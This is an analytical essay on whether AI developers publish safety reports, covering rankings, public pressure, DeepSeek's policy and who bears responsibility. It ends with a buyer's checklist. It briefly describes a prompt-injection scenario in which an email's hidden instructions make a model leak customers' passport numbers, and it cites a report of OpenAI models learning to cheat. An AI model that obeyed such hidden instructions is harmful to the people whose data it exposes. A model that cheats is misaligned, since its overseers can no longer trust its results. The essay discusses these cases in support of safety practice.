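The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the indicators, and it lets a company supply evidence that the graders would otherwise lack. But companies with good practices probably have more reason to answer, so answering the survey may not explain much of their lead. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with a policy position that a careful developer could reasonably reject.

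Still, publishing more documents doesn't guarantee a good grade. Anthropic leads with only a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure, ranks the lower-scoring companies differently, with DeepSeek ahead of Alibaba. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the evidence for that index, includes passages from the company's privacy policy about cookies and location data. Such disclosures are useful to customers but have little to do with cyberattacks.

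Tests of the models themselves can also produce a different ranking. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300, although Google ranks third in the Index and xAI seventh. A customer worried about misuse would learn more from FAR.AI's results. Anyone checking whether Google has promised to test its next model still needs the Index.

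### Does pressure work?

Google, OpenAI and xAI each published some safety results within about two months of press criticism in 2025, but some of those reports might have appeared without it. Google had already said that its report was coming. Late reports are also common among companies that attract less attention. In SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models, the median late result came 42 days after launch. A critic who complained about such a model on day 21 would have seen results three weeks later and could easily have mistaken them for a response. No separate card for GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have been published, despite criticism of its missing results.

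DeepSeek's change was faster and larger. On 27 October 2026 Fangcun AI published unflattering results for V4.1 Flash. By 3 December DeepSeek had paid for Concordia AI's test of another model, allowed the results to be published and issued its policy on releasing weights. The Future of Life Institute had also given DeepSeek an F in July and recommended that it publish a safety framework.

Criticism may have prompted DeepSeek's policy, but the timing suggests that DeepSeek had started work on it earlier. Concordia AI ran 36 evaluations and wrote an 84-page report, which would have been hard to arrange and finish in the four weeks after Fangcun AI's results. DeepSeek issued its policy about a week after that report, probably too soon for the findings to have prompted a new ethics committee and a full set of release rules. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy refers to red-line categories from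 a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek may therefore have learned more from working with Concordia AI, a consultancy, than from public criticism.

The company may have had other motives. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign demand for growth, and foreign customers may want evidence of safety. They also mention press reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. A company that wants to keep publishing weights might hope that its own strict policy would reassure officials. Safety was also being discussed across the industry that month. 刘 reports that OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January.

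Pressure probably affected DeepSeek's decision, but no public evidence shows how much. In a fairer test, a grader could list the silent developers, write to a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how many in each half had published results six months later.

There is already some direct evidence that asking companies for information works. The Future of Life Institute wrote its survey to fill gaps in what companies had published, and it prints their answers in full. When the Transparency Index let companies correct their records, the average score rose by almost ten points. In both cases, though, the most information came from companies that were willing to take part.

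Pressure hasn't held the most closely watched companies to their promises, which is the case against relying on it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Iowa Public Radio covered the finding in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

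These four companies have the highest grades in the Index. Several of them also published fuller frameworks during the same period, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they were telling the public more while promising less. This is roughly what one would expect if criticism and law make silence harmful to a company but competition makes a firm promise more harmful still. The promises might have weakened faster without scrutiny, but this can't be tested because there is no unwatched group of leading developers to compare them with. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in November also show that a company can slow down after weakening its promise to do so. But a delay that the company can reverse at will gives outsiders less assurance than a commitment.

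On this evidence, public pressure can probably get a company to publish a document that is easy to produce, but is much less likely to make it give up a release.

### Is silence itself a failing?

If a model turns out to be harmless, it may seem that nobody lost anything by not having a safety report. The argument that the developer still did something wrong has four premises:

1. Releasing a highly capable model exposes people to serious risks that they didn't choose and can't easily assess.
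2. The developer can learn about those risks earlier and more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Someone who exposes others to a serious risk should make a reasonable effort to understand it and tell them what they find, unless telling them would do more harm than good or cost too much.
4. A developer can publish a basic safety report without doing more harm than good and at a reasonable cost.

A developer that releases such a model without a report has therefore failed in a duty, whatever happens afterwards. A landlord who never has the gas boiler inspected has treated the tenants badly even if it never leaks. Without the duty to investigate in the third premise, a company could escape blame by running no tests and having nothing to report. The first premise limits the argument to models that add real risk, so it doesn't condemn a university group that releases a small model weaker than dozens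 already available.

A silent developer may have tested its model in private, so accusing it of negligence would be unfair without more evidence. Private tests can make a model safer if the company acts on them, but this argument concerns what other people can know, and a hospital can't adjust its precautions to a result it has never seen. The anonymised Chinese test results that ChinAI describes are of little use to it for the same reason. Chang and Hsiao offer a better excuse for some Chinese companies, reporting that Beijing's caution leads them to keep risk information confidential. A developer has less of a duty to publish what its government doesn't want published, but it could usually still name the tests it ran. DeepSeek's new policy promises considerably more than that.

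Anyone can test an open-weight model, which weakens the second premise. A silent developer that publishes weights leaves the public better informed than one that hides both its model and its results. But outsiders can't start testing until release day, when attackers also get the model, and somebody has to pay for the tests. If 200 businesses each spend $6,000 on the same test, they spend $1.2 million in total, when the developer could have run it once for $6,000 and shared the results with all of them. Outsiders also choose models for their own reasons. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks because a presidential plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. An obscure model from elsewhere may get no such evaluation.

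The burden of reporting is a good reason to expect fewer tests from a small developer, but a poor reason for it to publish nothing. Testing can be expensive, and Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on advanced chips leave them with less computing power for it. Reporting costs little by comparison. A small company can write that it ran two public tests on the released version, give the scores and admit that it did no biological testing. That might take an afternoon, and a buyer would then know exactly which tests to add.

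The most troubling objection, because it is often true, is that honest companies get criticised while silent ones escape. After OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its own models, Insurance Business ran the headline *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026). The Index contains another example. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and the reviewers criticised it because the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. They could not criticise competitors that may do the same or worse but haven't disclosed it.

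The remedy is for readers to stop giving silent developers the benefit of the doubt. Economists have a simple model of how this could work. Suppose four developers know that their models deserve safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers assume that any silent developer is average, at 50. The first two gain by publishing their scores. Buyers then work out that the remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes as well. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and buyers can infer almost as much from its silence as they could learn from a report.

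In practice the process can stall at any stage. Buyers may not notice that a report is missing, or may care only about price, and a developer that never ran the tests has no score to publish. The argument about silence also assumes that companies tell the truth. But it shows why a grader should give a missing result a low mark, and why a journalist who writes about a disclosed flaw should also name the competitors that have published nothing on the same subject. With those habits, the fourth objection would be much weaker. The argument then seems sound for models near the frontier, and less so the further a model is behind them.

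### Developer, host and deployer

A model often goes through several organizations before it reaches a user. The deployer, the business that puts the model into a product, may rent it from a host that had no part in training it. Concordia AI found that the safety of DeepSeek V4 Pro depended heavily on how it was hosted and deployed. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but without them it broke safety rules much more often.

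A reasonable principle is that each company should answer for what it controls and what it could have found out.

| | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in refusals, the decision to release | Testing the model and disclosing the results |
| Host | Filters, settings, compression, customer accounts | Saying what it has changed and which safeguards it runs |
| Deployer | The task, the tools and data the model can reach, further training | Testing the finished product and supervising it |

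Suppose Alder publishes the weights of a model without a report. A cloud company offers the model without filters and says so. A travel agency then connects the model to its customers' bookings, and an attacker uses instructions hidden in an email to make the model reveal the customers' passport numbers. The agency bears much of the responsibility, because it gave an untested model access to private data. The cloud company did what it promised. Alder is also to blame if it knew that the model obeyed a third of such hidden instructions, or could have found out with an ordinary test.

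If Alder had published that figure, the agency would have had no excuse for ignoring it. A candid report therefore moves some responsibility from the developer to the model's users, which gives the developer a selfish reason to write one. But blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, and the agency's carelessness doesn't cancel Alder's duty to warn other customers.

Contracts can divide the costs differently. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability, so a business that downloads them can't expect DeepSeek to cover its losses. If the business's insurance also excludes AI, it may have to bear the whole loss.

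### What a buyer should ask

A buyer has the most influence before signing, and should put these questions in writing to any developer that has no report.

| Question | If the answer is satisfactory | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which exact version will we use, and what safety tests have you run on it? | Read the results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and judge them as strictly as a published report | Treat "we tested it but can't show you" as no evidence. Test the model yourself or choose another |
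| How does it behave without your filters? | Plan your own filters around the weaknesses | If you will run the weights yourself, assume that the refusals can fail |
| Who outside the company has tested it, and were they free to publish? | Check the version, the dates and who paid | Look for uncommissioned tests, or pay for one if the use is important |
| When will you publish a safety report? | Put the date in the contract, with a right to leave if it passes | Sign only a short contract, and keep a second supplier ready |
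| Will you tell us about serious incidents, and warn us before you change the model? | Write the notice period into the contract and repeat your tests after each change | Use a version that can't change, or keep the model away from critical work |
| Who pays if the model causes a loss? | Get the promise in writing and check its limit | Read your own policy for AI exclusions, and limit the use to losses you could afford |

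If the developer says it tested only a related model, the buyer should ask how the two models differ. Extra computation, new tools or further training are reasons to repeat the tests of ability. If the developer says its model is too weak to need testing, it should be able to name a stronger model that is already available and show the scores. If the developer doesn't reply at all, the buyer should plan as if it had answered "no" to every question.

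How much missing safety documentation matters to a buyer depends on the job. A shop that wants help with product descriptions, which an employee will read before they go online, can reasonably use an undocumented model after a few checks of its own. A bank that wants an agent to move customers' money should refuse an undocumented model unless it can get equivalent evidence, either privately from the developer or from its own tests. Many buyers are somewhere in between, and they can start with a trial in which the model has no access to private data and can't act without approval, then give it more freedom as their own results come in.

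A small customer may get no answer from a large developer, but an industry association or a government purchasing office can send the same questions on behalf of hundreds of buyers. Either can also publish the replies and list the questions the developer left unanswered.
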